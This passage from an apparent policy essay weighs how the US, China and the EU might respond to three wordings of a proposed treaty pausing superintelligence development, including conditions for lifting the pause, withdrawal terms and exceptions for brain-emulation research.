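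Supporters of an open-ended pause can reply that members need to agree only on the conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a field of alignment research with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an AI project under worldwide monitoring. Living researchers, narrow AI systems or emulated scientists could all help meet these conditions. Members would not have promised to wait for emulation, but its advocates could still try to show that it worked.

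Biologists set a modest precedent in 1974, when they suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA without first having to agree on what genetic engineering was for. They resumed most of the experiments after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, recommended safety rules. However, they were a small profession with a shared interest in resuming, and no army depended on the result.

Somebody would still have to judge whether the conditions held. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires every member of the Executive Council to consent to an amendment, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes.

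A dissatisfied member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could attack its data centres as a last resort. These terms would stop a country from joining, building up its industry and then leaving. They would also make joining a much more serious decision, so a cautious government would want to settle the conditions and who would judge them before it signed. A ban that lapsed unless members renewed it would be easier to join, but a single refusal might end it.

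### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

No government has commented publicly on these three drafts, so the last three columns below are inference. The entries describe how the wording affects *V*, which is separate from whether the government wants a pause at all.

| Government | Position on record | Purpose draft | Exception draft | Plain draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Will not give up its lead in AI | Probably lowers *V* | Might raise *V* slightly | Little effect |
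| Beijing | Suspects that slowdowns protect American dominance | Could raise or lower *V* | Probably raises *V* | Might lower *V* |
| Brussels | Funds brain models as research tools and protects human dignity in law | Probably lowers *V* | Raises *V* if the exception is narrow | Little effect |

Trump's main objections to slowing down, that America would lose its lead and trillions of dollars, apply to all three drafts. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. An administration that saw little risk of catastrophe would not sign, whatever the wording. If an accident made it more willing, naming emulation as the purpose would probably lose it evangelical support and offer technology investors nothing for decades. An exception for emulation research would at least give American companies and laboratories a lawful use for some of their chips, though some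 companies might then relabel their AI research as brain research.

Beijing would probably be suspicious of a purpose proposed by a non-profit in California. But the China Brain Project pursues brain-inspired AI alongside medicine, and officials confident in that programme might see emulation as a race they could win. Their view would probably depend on which country hosted the emulations and whose scientists became the donors. The plain draft is particularly dangerous for China because its research rules could later extend to brain-inspired AI. Beijing would therefore have more reason than the others to ask for a written exception, and Washington would have reason to question the request. A seat equal to America's on the Executive Council would appeal to Beijing under any of the drafts.

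The European Union would have no such seat at first, and would probably object to that first. The purpose draft would also be the hardest for it to ratify. When a treaty covers powers that the member states have kept, each state normally has to ratify it alongside the Union, so a single national parliament opposed to emulation could delay Europe's participation in the halt. The plain draft would avoid that dispute. Europe might prefer even more a narrow exception that protected models of disease but banned running a complete copy of a person. That ban would also rule out the emulated scientists whom some advocates of a pause are counting on.
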